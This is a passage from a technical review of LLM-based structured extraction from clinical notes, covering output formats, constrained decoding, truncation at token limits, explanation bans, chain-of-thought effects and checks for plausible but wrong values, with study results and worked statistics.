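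*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared 11 models with and without constrained decoding. The constraints often improved the performance of base models, which are trained only to continue text. They often made models trained to follow instructions worse at generating text, but those models' classification performance stayed stable. The study found that constraints pushed models away from the natural wording they would otherwise tend to produce and toward structured text that they generated with less confidence.

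This seems to conflict with the small accuracy loss from constrained decoding in *The Format Tax*, but the prompts may explain the difference. A constraint does less harm when the prompt already leads the model to produce output the constraint permits. Schall and de Melo report that constrained decoding works well only with adapted prompts and enough examples. Lee and colleagues always included some information about the format in the prompt when they enforced it, because enforcement without it produced incoherent output.

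### What happens in extraction tasks

Extraction may require dozens of answers from one text, whereas reasoning tests usually have one answer per question, so a format can also affect how many items the model lists. Del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025), in *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, tested this with six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The task was to find diseases, symptoms and procedures in 90 English clinical cases machine-translated from Spanish.

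One prompt specified no format. Another asked for three simple lists, one for each type of entity. The last asked for JSON in which every entity had its own entry with a name and a category. The scoring program searched each output for the terms in the reference labels, whatever the layout. These are the F1 scores for the three best models:

| Model | No format | Three lists | JSON entries |
|---|---|---|---|
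| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.595 | 0.531 | 0.321 |
| Code Llama 7B Instruct | 0.549 | 0.358 | 0.318 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.361 | 0.418 | 0.209 |

By the definition above, requiring JSON lowered Mixtral's F1 by 0.274. Almost all of the loss was in recall, which fell from 0.428 to 0.193, while precision stayed above 0.95. Precision could hardly have fallen, because the program looked only for terms that were in the reference labels. In one published example, Mixtral named about twenty items when asked for three lists but wrote only two entries when asked for JSON, one of which was "sub-Saharan origin" with the category "not applicable".

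JSON made Mixtral's output easier for the program to read. The program found at least one correctly formatted entity in 98% of the JSON answers, compared with 86% of the three-list answers. But Mixtral found fewer entities when it answered in JSON, so readability alone would have been a misleading basis for choosing between the two formats.

However, the JSON prompt was also longer, used different verbs and included a sample answer with placeholders. The experiment is good evidence that changing a prompt and its format together can greatly reduce recall, but it does not show how much of the loss came from JSON itself. The models are also old.

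Other extraction studies have compared formats with one another. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues tested 13 open models on finding entities and on filling in the details of spoken requests. Switching between JSON, XML and simple name-value pairs changed F1 by 2 to 46 points. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports that format alone changed F1 by more than 40% in some settings where models had been fine-tuned (trained further on the task). Fine-tuning therefore does not always make a model's accuracy independent of format.

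*LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) reports that, in extraction from scientific papers, JSON and YAML scores differed by about 16 points for both Gemma and Mistral but were fairly stable for ChatGPT and Llama. In YAML, Gemma and Mistral often invented numbered field names such as "Task_1" and "Task_2" instead of putting several values under "Task". A program that expected one field would miss those values even when they were correct. This part of the gap is a parsing problem that software could fix by merging the fields.

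### Schema enforcement on Japanese case reports

Han, Yagahara and colleagues published a much more controlled clinical comparison in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (November 2026). They used published case reports about rare diseases and 113 entity categories, which distinguish, for example, a finding in the patient from one in someone else, and an affirmed finding from a negated one. The test set had 433 sentences from 36 documents.

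The researchers gave nine open models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, a prompt without examples that asked for a JSON list. Each entry had to contain a label and the exact words from the sentence. They ran the prompt with and without an enforced JSON Schema, which also limited the labels to the 109 in the prompt. Because both conditions requested JSON, the experiment measured how enforcing the schema during decoding changed accuracy, but not how asking for JSON changed it.

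The main score was a relaxed F1, which counted an answer as correct if it had the right label and its text contained the reference text or was contained in it. For seven models, enforcing the schema changed this score by between −0.014 and +0.008. MedGemma 27B had the highest score without enforcement, at only 0.337, and no model exceeded that with enforcement.

So format errors were not the main reason for the low scores. The models had to choose among more than a hundred closely related labels without having seen how the annotators used them. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,672 labeled sentences, the eight largest reached relaxed F1 scores of 0.882 to 0.914. This gain is far larger than any effect of the schema, though some of it may come from other settings that also changed.

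Enforcement did much more harm to LLM-jp-4 32B, one of the two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its score fell from 0.150 to zero. The schema applied from the start of the response, so the model could not write its usual reasoning and returned no correct entities. SIP-jmed 13B, already close to zero, fell from 0.025 to 0.016.

The researchers then let both models reason freely and enforced the schema only on the final answer. The scores rose to 0.172 and 0.048, slightly above the original results without enforcement. The models had up to 900 extra tokens for this answer, so separating it from the reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, the fall to zero is a strong reason to check where the constraint begins before enforcing a schema on a reasoning model.

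### When the answer runs out of space

The same Japanese study found a larger effect from the limit that software usually sets on the number of tokens in a language model's response. The model stops when it reaches this limit, even in the middle of a list. An encoder such as BERT avoids this problem because it labels the words in the input instead of writing out a list.

Han and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models with a limit of 900 tokens and again with a larger limit, which was 4,096 tokens for most models and 2,600 for the two LLM-jp-3.1 models. They also trained two BERT models on the same sentences. The table gives relaxed F1 and the number of sentences that reached the limit in one of the three training runs.

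| Model | F1 at 900 tokens | F1 at larger limit | Sentences cut off at 900 | Sentences cut off at larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.829 | 0.914 | 86 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.830 | 0.907 | 84 | 2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.817 | 0.894 | 85 | 3 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | 0.819 | 0.882 | 82 | 6 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 1.8B | 0.781 | 0.833 | 81 | 10 |
| BERT, trained on clinical records | 0.836 | no output limit | – | – |
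| BERT, trained on Wikipedia | 0.841 | no output limit | – | – |

Raising the limit from 900 tokens increased the F1 of all nine language models by 0.052 to 0.085. At 900 tokens, all nine scored below both BERT models, but at the larger limit, the eight with at least 13 billion parameters scored above both. Testing only the lower limit would therefore have made BERT seem better at reading these reports.

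Output reached the 900-token limit for only about a fifth of the sentences, but those sentences contained about half of the entities. That is roughly 80 entities per sentence, or about 11 tokens per entity for the label, text, field names and punctuation. Among the larger models, recall was 0.57 to 0.59 on these sentences and 0.91 to 0.94 on the rest. Since each group had about half of the entities, overall recall was about 0.75. Raising the limit changed precision little, because entries completed before the cutoff can still be correct.

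The scores improved at every step as the limit rose from 512 tokens to the maximum, with the trained model unchanged, which is strong evidence that truncation caused much of the loss. Truncation probably does not explain the whole difference in recall, because sentences with many entities may also be harder to read.

Truncation is easy to miss after repair. The scoring program kept the complete entries from a broken list and closed the list where it could. The repaired output was readable and looked as if the model had overlooked the later entities. A hospital using a similar repair would store an incomplete list with no visible error. Before repairing a response, the program should therefore record whether it reached the length limit.

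The output format affects how soon a response reaches the token limit. JSON that repeats "label" and "text" for every entity uses more tokens than three plain lists, so fewer entities fit. The simplest fix is to raise the limit. If the model cannot write a longer response, a team can split the note into parts or ask for drugs and problems in separate calls. However, splitting the note may separate a heading such as "Family history" from the diseases listed under it.

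### What the studies actually compare

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which part of the format cost each study measured.

| Study | What it compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | free-form text, format requests and JSON mode | prompt and decoder, with some parsing failures |
| Lee and colleagues | free-form text, format requests and enforcement | prompt and decoder separately |
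| Yuan and colleagues | free-form text and format requests, in the main experiments | prompt only |
| Del Moral-González and colleagues | free-form text and two requested formats | prompt, including other changes in wording |
| Han and colleagues | a JSON request with and without enforcement | decoder only |
| Lepagnol and colleagues | several requested formats | one format against another |

The small schema effect in the Japanese study is therefore compatible with the large loss in the English one. A model could lose a lot of recall when it is prompted for JSON and then lose nothing more when software enforces the format. The Japanese study had no free-form condition, so it could not measure the first loss.

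The effect of a required format also depends on the task. Restricting answers to a list can improve accuracy in classification, while a template that shortens the working can reduce it in math. Extraction involves varying amounts of reasoning. Copying a dose needs little, but interpreting an ambiguous abbreviation may need more. A single average for a whole form could therefore hide a loss of accuracy in the few fields that require interpretation.

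The choice of model matters just as much. In *The Format Tax*, the newer closed models lost little accuracy when asked for a specific format, while several open models of similar age lost more. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so a hospital using one would need to measure the format's effect on accuracy itself.

### Running the comparison on local notes

A local test can use the three conditions from the start of this section and add two-pass extraction as a fourth. Several things must stay the same throughout:

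- the exact version of the model, its temperature and its reasoning settings;
- the notes and the reference labels;
- the field definitions, permitted values and rules for missing information;
- the clinical content of any examples, with only their layout changed;
- a token limit high enough that no response reaches it;
- the rules for repairing, normalizing and matching answers.

The field definitions are the easiest part of the comparison to get wrong, because a template often contains information about the task, such as the three permitted values for a problem's status. If the free-form prompt omits those values, the comparison will measure the benefit of knowing them along with the effect of the format. The free-form prompt should therefore list them in a sentence.

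Free-form answers are also harder to score, because the facts have to be extracted from ordinary text. If a language model extracts them, its mistakes lower the free-form score and make the accuracy lost to the required format look too small. Tam and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo against people on 300 responses and found that it extracted the right final answer in 97.7% of them. Those responses had one answer each, and long lists of drugs and problems will probably produce more mistakes. A clinician or trained annotator should extract the facts from a sample by hand, without knowing the reference labels.

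Because every condition uses the same notes, the team can compare the answers in pairs. Suppose a model decides whether each of 200 patients has ever smoked:

| | Right with the format | Wrong with the format |
|---|---|---|
| Right in free-form text | 160 | 12 |
| Wrong in free-form text | 5 | 23 |

Accuracy is 172/200 (86%) in free form and 165/200 (82.5%) with the required format, a drop of 3.5 points. Only the 17 patients whose results differ can show whether the format mattered. Of these, 12 were correct only in free form and 5 only with the format. If the format made no difference, each of the 17 would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 14% of the time, so this test cannot rule out chance. With the same proportions in 800 patients, the split would be 48 to 20, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

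This calculation, known as McNemar's test, works for single answers that are right or wrong. For lists scored with F1, Han and colleagues drew random sets of documents from their test set 2,000 times and recalculated the scores each time. The spread of the results shows how much the difference between two systems depends on which documents were in the test. They drew whole documents because sentences from the same report tend to resemble each other. For the same reason, a hospital with several notes per patient should keep each patient's notes together when drawing samples.

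Running the free-form condition twice also helps, because it shows how many answers change from randomness alone. In *The Format Tax*, about 24% of answers that were right in free-form text became wrong when a format was requested, although average accuracy fell by only about four points. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some of those answers would have changed in a second free-form run too.

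The results also help the team decide what to fix. If accuracy falls as soon as the prompt requests the format, the team can try a simpler template or two-pass extraction. If it falls only when the format is enforced, the schema may lack a value the model needs, put the answer before the evidence, or block the model's reasoning. If recall is low mainly on notes with many entities, the team can start by checking whether the responses reached the token limit.

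## Deciding whether to forbid explanations

Many extraction prompts, such as those in BRIDGE, include an *explanation ban*, an instruction to return only the answer, with no reasoning or comment. The ban is mainly meant to make the output easier to parse. It also stops the model from writing out its reasoning before the answer, which may change the answer, and it means a reviewer has to check the answer against the whole note.

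Easier parsing alone is a weak reason to forbid explanations. A template can include a field for the explanation, software can enforce the template, and the program that parses the answer can ignore that field. The decision therefore depends mainly on accuracy, cost and how much a reviewer needs to see.

### Explanations before and after the answer

Because a language model writes its output in order, an explanation can influence an answer only if it comes first. Suppose a template puts the answer first, and a model returns this for the invented note:

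```
{"problem": "type 2 diabetes", "person": "patient",
 "reason": "The note lists T2DM."}
```

The model had already written "patient" when it began the reason, so the reason cannot have informed that answer. The model will also tend to write a reason that fits the answer it has just given. With the order reversed, the output might be:

```
{"reason": "The note says that the mother has T2DM.",
 "problem": "type 2 diabetes", "person": "mother"}
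```

Now the words "the mother" are already in the text when the model fills in the person, which makes "mother" a more likely choice.

Let x be the note, e the explanation and a the answer. If the answer comes first, the model chooses it with probability p(a | x) and then writes the explanation with probability p(e | x, a). If the explanation comes first, the probabilities are p(e | x) and p(a | x, e). The answer depends on e only in the second case. This dependence can also do harm, because a model that begins with "The note lists T2DM among the patient's problems" will probably answer "patient" even if the explanation is wrong.

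Banning an explanation that follows a single answer saves tokens and cannot make that answer less accurate. In a list, however, the explanation of the first item comes before the second item and could influence it.

### What happened in BRIDGE

To test chain-of-thought prompting, Wu and colleagues replaced BRIDGE's ban on explanations with an instruction to work step by step and "PROVIDE DETAILED ANALYSIS BEFORE THE RESULT". They left the rest of each prompt unchanged. They report that only 11 of the 95 models improved, all slightly, and most got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 44.8 to 43.3, and GPT-4o's from 44.2 to 40.7.

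BRIDGE compared prompts that forbid explanations with prompts that require a detailed analysis, and requiring the analysis usually lowered the score. It did not test a prompt that left the model free to explain or not, so the result does not show that forbidding explanations is better than not mentioning them in the prompt.

The same group examined the drop more closely in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They used the same models and tasks but counted 13 models that improved, ten of them by less than a point. They also tested four more pairs of prompts on four open models. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered every model's score with every pair, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, so an unlucky choice of words did not cause the drop. But all five direct prompts banned explanations, so the neutral condition is still untested.

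Weaker models lost more. The top fifth of models lost an average of 5.8% of their score and the bottom fifth 9.9%.

### Why the scores fell

The BRIDGE study's proposed explanation is that models lack the medical knowledge to reason accurately through several steps, and that writing more gives them more chances to invent something. The follow-up offers some support for this.

The researchers sorted four models' answers to each task into ten groups by the length of the reasoning. The longer the reasoning, the further performance fell below that of direct answers to the same questions. For GPT-4o, the loss grew from roughly 5% to 15%. The researchers also used a program to find the medical concepts in each text and in the model's reasoning about it. The loss was smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the concepts in the text. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units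 and abbreviations, which are common in clinical notes.

These are correlations, and a confusing note could cause both a long analysis and a wrong answer. Comparing answers to the same question only partly corrects for this. The pattern reverses across models in BRIDGE, where the recent large models that wrote more tended to score higher on classification, probably because many of them were strong reasoning models.

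The follow-up also used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning for three kinds of error: hallucinations (claims that the text or medical knowledge does not support), omissions of important facts, and incomplete reasoning. The last column of this table shows the total points each model lost across all 87 tasks.

| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incomplete | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
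| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| Me-LLaMA 70B | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 |

A clinical expert checked a random sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. One error the expert noticed was treating a past condition as current, which would matter a great deal in extraction.

The table is weak evidence that hallucination caused the lower scores. GPT-4o hallucinated about a third as often as Llama 3.3 but lost slightly more points. The error analysis covered no extraction tasks, only one task on predicting death and two on diagnosis. Direct answers also contain no reasoning to inspect, so a model may make the same mistakes without writing them down.

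Format failures are another possible cause of the lower scores, since chain-of-thought prompting reduced the valid-output rate for 62 models. For some models, these failures could explain most of the drop. The valid-output rate of Mistral Small 24B (January 2025 version) fell from 90.1% to 78.7%, and its score fell from about 37.5 to 31.6. If its valid answers had stayed equally accurate and invalid ones had scored zero, its score would have fallen to 37.5 × 78.7 / 90.1 = 32.8. Format failures could therefore account for up to 4.7 of the 5.9 points lost.

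For other models, invalid answers do not explain any of the drop in score. Llama 3.3 70B gave slightly more valid answers with chain-of-thought prompting (99.3%, up from 98.8%), but its score still fell by three points.

The valid-output rate can also miss lists that end early because the analysis used up the space, since these may still be readable. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) shows how much scores on math problems can depend on how a program handles cut-off text. When reasoning and answer had to share 512 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model scored below 6% if the program accepted only finished answers and 56.9% if it also searched the cut-off text for a number.

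Some answers scored as wrong may be reasonable. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (2026) used CLIP, a set of discharge notes that also appears in BRIDGE. It traced many errors to a mismatch between the model's reasoning and the annotators' conventions, for example on actions that a note only implies. More reasoning about what a note implies could move a model's answers further from labels that follow a rigid rule.

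Weak medical knowledge is probably not the only cause either. In *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), turning on reasoning made Qwen3 8B less accurate at extracting facts about historical figures from Hunan. The researchers attribute this to "over-reasoning", in which the model adds facts from its own knowledge that are not in the source. That could happen in any subject where the task is to report what a text says.

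### Reasoning models still reason under a ban

A ban on explanations applies to the visible answer. A reasoning model can still write a reasoning trace first, so its "direct" answer may come after reasoning anyway. For such a model, a chain-of-thought prompt is a request to reason a second time.

Some Qwen3 models make it possible to separate the two, because users can turn the reasoning trace ("thinking") on or off. These are their BRIDGE scores:

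| Model | Thinking off, explanation banned | Thinking off, analysis required | Thinking on, explanation banned | Thinking on, analysis required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

All four models did best with thinking on and explanations forbidden, so reasoning before the answer does not always hurt clinical work. Better formatting cannot explain the gains of the three larger models, because their valid-output rates were slightly lower with thinking on. Thinking may help more than a requested explanation because developers train models specifically to produce useful reasoning traces, whereas a request for a "detailed analysis" may just produce more text.

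Studies of newer models have mixed results on how much reasoning is worth using. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which has models audit patient records, ran Claude Opus 4.8 at three levels of reasoning effort on 148 tasks. Accuracy was 71.6% at low effort and 72.3% at medium and high effort, a difference of one task. High effort used 72% more tokens than low effort.

*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) turned thinking on and off in a Qwen model that judged whether patients met the criteria for a trial. Thinking changed F1, averaged over the answer categories, by +2.4, +3.0 and −2.9 points on three datasets. All three changes could have been due to chance, while the typical job took 2.3 to 4.3 times as long. With thinking on, the model also lost some correct "insufficient information" answers on two of the datasets, six on one and five on the other. These numbers are small,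 but a team should watch for such losses, because a "not documented" value serves no purpose if the model infers "yes" or "no" when the information is missing.

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), a study of German tumor diagnoses, found that thinking did not improve the accuracy of Qwen3 models and often reduced it. Thinking also made the models more than 100 times slower.

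Outside medicine, more effort has helped a lot. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) tested three AI coding agents on 100 long-tail documents. Going from low to extra-high effort raised F1 from 75.8 to 92.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 51.3 to 89.3 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from 78.2 to 92.4 for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's cost rose from 5.5 to 43 cents a page. Coding agents may use extra effort to write programs and check their work, so the gains may not carry over to a single call that reads one note. None of the clinical studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 at several levels of effort on ordinary note extraction.

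### A case where asking for only the value raised scores

Forbidding explanations appeared to help in *LLM FHIR Eval*, a test by the company Flexpa. The test gives a model a record in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and a question about it. This is much easier than reading a clinical note because the information is already in labeled fields.

A "minimalist" prompt just asks for the answer. A "specialist" prompt demands the specific answer without explanation. Thirteen of the 14 models scored higher with the specialist prompt:

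| Model | Minimalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 90.3% |
| o3, high effort | 90.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.3% | 81.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 could probably read more than a third of these simple records even before it was told not to explain. Flexpa describes the score as "pass@1", the share of questions answered correctly on the first attempt, but does not state how the program decides whether an answer matches. If it requires the exact value, a correct sentence such as "The patient's birth date is 4 May 1970" would fail. The results fit that explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 all passed exactly 26 of 72 questions with the minimalist prompt, an unlikely coincidence if they were misreading the records.

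The specialist prompt also adds instructions to return "N/A" when the record has no answer, to include units and not to make assumptions. Any of these could raise the score, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of banning explanations. It is a good example of how clear output instructions can help, but it provides little evidence about whether explanations affect how the model reads the record.

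*Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* has a related problem. When its prompts asked for only the answer, the researchers also scored more strictly, rejecting any response with additional text, so a change in score could come from either the prompt or the scoring.

### Reasons and quotations as evidence

A written reason may help a reviewer, but it may not be the real cause of the answer. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the reasons GPT-5.4 gave with tests of which input features were enough to produce its answers. In a task about recommending advisors, 76% of responses without reasoning left out a feature that mattered more than one they cited. High reasoning effort reduced this to 40%. In a second task on monitoring prompts, the share fell from 25% to 3%. Reasoning made the explanations more faithful, but any one of them could still be incomplete.

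A quotation avoids this problem because its value doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. If the model attributes diabetes to the patient and quotes "Mother has T2DM", a reviewer can see the error. Software can also search the note for the quoted words. In the study by Wiest and colleagues, this would have caught a sentence about confusion, which Llama 2 had invented. A fluent rationale such as "The patient has a documented history of diabetes" is much harder to check.

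A real quotation can still mislead. It may come from an outdated passage that someone copied forward, or leave out the "Family history" heading above it. No quotation can prove that a note never mentions smoking, so a reviewer who doubts a "not documented" answer still has to search the note.

### Four practical designs

*Answer only* is the cheapest design to run and the easiest to parse. It suits values that the note states directly, such as a dose, and models that already reason in a separate trace. It saves less if people have to review many answers, because they must search the whole note for the evidence.

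A reasoning field before the answer uses more tokens and time, and BRIDGE suggests that it can also reduce accuracy. It makes most sense when a value must be worked out from several statements. If a letter reports two seizures in the past six weeks, for example, the model has to calculate a rate. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) trained open models on written reasoning that identifies the relevant passages, interprets the dates and calculates the frequency, so a clinician can check each step against the letter.

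*A supporting quotation beside each value* is usually the better choice when people will review the results. The quotation should come before the value so that it can inform the answer:

```
{"quote": "Mother has T2DM", "problem": "type 2 diabetes",
 "status": "present", "person": "mother"}
```

Quotations can also require far fewer words than rationales. On the Turin form, ten-word quotations for the 5.7 items that an average note supports would add about 57 words, while 20-word rationales for each of the 134 items would add 2,680.

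The prompt should require an exact quotation for every "no" as well as every "yes". Even recent models have trouble distinguishing "no" from "not documented". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano three versions of a prompt for hospital discharge summaries, one of which asked for quotations first. Most of the disagreement between versions disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show which version was best. But requiring a quoted denial gives the model a clear rule, which is to answer "not documented" when it can't find one.

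*Two-pass extraction* keeps the explanation in the first, free-form answer and out of the database, but it requires a second call. It suits models that have no reasoning trace and lose accuracy when filling in a template directly.

More passes can also help when fields depend on one another, as a cancer's overall stage depends on the size and spread of the tumor. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), a model repeatedly checked its answers against each other, the note and retrieved medical knowledge until the answers stopped changing. Accuracy on tumor stage rose from 68.0% to 83.3% in 100 lung cancer cases. Some of that gain may have come from the retrieved knowledge, and each round of checking takes more computation, so this design is easier to justify for cancer staging than for copying a list of drugs.

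## Finding values that are well formed but wrong

A schema can require a dose to be a number, but it cannot confirm that the patient takes that dose. Checking the dose means comparing it with the note, the other extracted values or a second reading of the same text. Each comparison catches only some kinds of error.

### Errors that pass the format check

| Error | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
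| Invented value | The record lists a headache that the note never mentions | A doctor investigates a symptom nobody reported |
| Omission | The note lists warfarin, a blood thinner, but the drug list does not | A doctor prescribes something that interacts with it |
| Missed negation | "No penicillin allergy" becomes "allergy: penicillin" | The patient gets a less suitable antibiotic |
| Wrong person | The mother's breast cancer becomes the patient's | A registry counts a cancer the patient does not have |
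| Wrong date | A stroke in 2015 gets the date of the note, 2025 | A drug study counts it as a side effect |
| Wrong unit | 100 micrograms of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, becomes 100 mg | A thousandfold overdose, if someone prescribes from the record |
| Guess where the note is silent | The note doesn't mention smoking, and the field reads "never smoked" | The patient misses lung cancer screening |

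*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports several of these errors, which clinicians found in a GPT model's summaries of emergency visits. The model filled gaps where identifying details had been removed from the notes, in one case with the word "headache". One summary reversed the result of an eye-movement test, and another described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker.

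An invented value and a guess look the same in a database, but they can have different causes. A guess often comes from a form that requires an answer, like the smoking question with only "yes" and "no". Invented values can come from information outside the text. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a model given a patient's age and history along with a scan report described a rib fracture that the report did not confirm. Irrelevant text has a similar effect. The models in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) returned values for parts of the record with no evidence, until the researchers told them to return nothing in such cases.

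The seven kinds do not cover everything. A model can also find the right sentence but change its meaning, as when a chart summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate" (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*).

### Four studies from 2026

Four clinical studies indicate how often wrong values occur and which checks find them. Two have come up already: *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, on X-ray studies of the heart's arteries, and the lung study by Chen and colleagues. The other two are *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026), on prostate cancer, and *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction* (Poser, Klimas and colleagues, 2026), on multiple sclerosis.

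| Study | Texts | Fields | Models | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angiography study | 1,342 Portuguese reports from one hospital | 10 measurements per report | five small open models | values entered by cardiology residents |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 clinic notes | 10 yes-or-no questions | 12, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1 | answers agreed by three lung physicians |
| Nachbar and colleagues | 323 German notes on 100 patients | 61 per patient | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | routine study data, with an expert check for the ten test patients |
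| Poser and colleagues | 30 German outpatient reports | 18 per report | five commercial models in the final comparison | answers agreed by four doctors |

The angiography study looked for FFR and iFR, two pressure measurements that show how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, in each of five vessels. Most reports contained only one or two measurements, so 86.4% of the fields were empty. Without examples in the prompt, four of the five models had F1 scores between 0.874 and 0.880 for detecting measurements, compared with 0.776 for a hand-written search program. For Llama 3 8B, the published scores imply that it found about 1,610 of the 1,820 measurements but gave the wrong value for about 95 of them. It also filled in about 235 fields that should have been empty.

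Three worked examples made little difference to Llama, whose F1 went from 0.878 to 0.871. The layout of the JSON template mattered much more for some models. When the template grouped the ten fields by vessel instead of listing them separately, Mistral 7B's F1 fell from 0.874 to 0.714, while GPT-OSS 20B's stayed at 0.88. Constrained generation lowered Llama's F1 to 0.816 and GPT-OSS's to 0.723, although neither model had produced any unreadable output without it. The constrained prompt also moved the instructions for each field into the schema, so the constraint may not be the only cause.

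In the lung study, accuracy depended more on the question than on which of the leading models answered it. Nearly every model was right about whether patients had sarcoidosis, a disease that doctors usually confirm by biopsy and record clearly. Accuracy was generally 80% to 90% on whether breathing symptoms had worsened. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 97.5% of the time overall, and seven of the 12 models did not differ significantly from the physicians. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a precision of 0.959 but a recall of 0.796, so its "yes" answers were rarely wrong, but it missed about a fifth of the true ones.

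Nachbar and colleagues developed their prompts on 90 patients, where the smaller Llama matched 83.6% of the reference values, and then tested them on ten more, where it matched 83.8%. The larger Llama did slightly worse. The test results divide as follows:

| Result | Share of fields |
|---|---|
| Both gave the same value | 79.0% |
| Both gave "unknown" | 4.8% |
| They gave different values | 8.6% |
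| The model gave a value where the reference had "unknown" or nothing | 5.5% |
| The model gave "unknown" where the reference had a value | 2.0% |

This breakdown is more useful than a single accuracy figure because the last three rows need different remedies. But ten patients from one hospital are too few to estimate rates precisely.

### Looking for the value in the note

The simplest content check is *source matching*. Software searches the note for each extracted value in the forms the note might use (such as 0.83 and 0,83) and flags or deletes any value it can't find.

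The angiography study deleted them. The effect can be worked out from the precision, recall and value accuracy before and after the check. These counts are approximate:

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | GPT-OSS with constraints, before | GPT-OSS with constraints, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values in fields that should be empty | 235 | 235 | 765 | 225 |
| Wrong numbers | 95 | 95 | 205 | 95 |
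| Correct values | 1,515 | 1,505 | 1,255 | 1,250 |

Source matching removes numbers that don't occur in the report. For GPT-OSS with constrained generation, it removed about 540 false entries and 110 wrong numbers, but only about five correct values. For Llama, almost all the values it removed were correct, so nearly all of Llama's false entries must have been numbers that do occur in the report. Some may have been real measurements that the residents failed to record. Others may have belonged to a different vessel or to the other index, and source matching can't detect numbers put in the wrong field.

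The software deleted correct values because of typing errors in the reports. Doctors had written ",93" and "089", the models had returned 0.93 and 0.89, and the software could not find those numbers in the text. Flagging unmatched values for a person to review is safer than deleting them.

A stricter version searches only the passage that the model quotes and requires the name of the test to appear there too. This would catch a potassium result in the sodium field, but it will not detect a missed negation, because the words "chest pain" also occur in "Denies chest pain". It will also not detect a finding about someone other than the patient, or an old sentence that someone copied forward. An answer such as "smoking: no" may have no matching words in the note.

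### Plausible ranges and rules between fields

For a range check, clinicians set the lowest and highest believable values for each field and unit, and software flags anything outside them. A dose of 100 mg of levothyroxine would fail. Two dates that Llama produced in a study by Nachbar and colleagues would also fail, one with a 19th month and one in 1901, the code for a missing date. But the model also dated one diagnosis to January 2020 instead of November 2020, and no range check could catch that error. Limits also have to be wide, because very sick patients have extreme results, and those are the most important to keep.

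The angiography study used a range check to remove numbers that a model had copied from worked examples in the prompt. One prompt contained examples with impossible measurements, and the software then deleted any impossible value from the output. Llama's F1 was 0.871 with both ordinary and impossible examples, so copying was probably not a significant problem for that model.

*Cross-field rules* compare values with each other. Poser and colleagues point out that in multiple sclerosis, a score below 2.0 on the standard disability scale means by definition that the patient has no trouble walking. If a model returns a score of 1.5 and a walking distance of 100 meters, one of the two must be wrong. In the prostate study, Llama confused the stage doctors estimate before treatment with the stage a laboratory determines from removed tissue. Nachbar and colleagues suggest asking separately whether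 the patient had the prostate removed. A rule could then reject a laboratory stage for any patient who still has a prostate.

*Who labels best?* used such rules to decide which labels people needed to check. It covered reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, with 14 fields per report. If a field held a value outside the permitted list or contradicted another field, two radiologists read the full report.

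A broken rule shows that something is wrong but not which value to change. Rules also miss errors that are consistent with each other. If a model copies a whole entry from an outdated drug list, the name, dose and route will all fit together.

### Running the model again

Another check is to run the same prompt on the same note several times, keep the most common answer and flag fields where the runs differ. This needs a temperature above zero.

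Running a model repeatedly reveals answers that change between runs, but not mistakes that it makes every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave nearly the same answers in all ten runs of the lung study and was wrong about 30% of the time. Nachbar and colleagues took a majority vote over five outputs for every note, and 8.6% of test fields still had conflicting values after the vote.

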